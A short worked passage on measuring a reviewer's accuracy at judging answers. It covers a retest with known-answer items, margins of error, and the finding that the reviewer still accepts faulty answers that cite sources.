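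Suppose the reviewer gets 90% of those 48 right and accepts the 152 answers with sources, of which 136 are sound. That makes about 179 correct verdicts out of 200, or 90%, compared with 68% under the old rule.

To retest the reviewer, the organizer prepares 40 new known-answer items. Half are faulty, half lack sources and half restate the question, in every combination. The reviewer rejects 5 of the 20 that restate the question and 5 of the 20 that don't, so there is no sign of the old rule. But with only 20 items on each side, the margin of error on the difference is about 27 percentage points, so a weaker version of the rule could remain. Another 40 items a month later would narrow the margin to about 19 points and show whether the correction has lasted.

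In the retest, the reviewer caught 9 of the 10 faulty answers without sources but accepted all 10 that had them. Overall accuracy was 70%, below the 90% expected in ordinary work, because the organizer had deliberately included many faulty answers with sources. An ordinary week has 16 such answers, and the reviewer now accepts them all. The next lesson should cover opening the sources.
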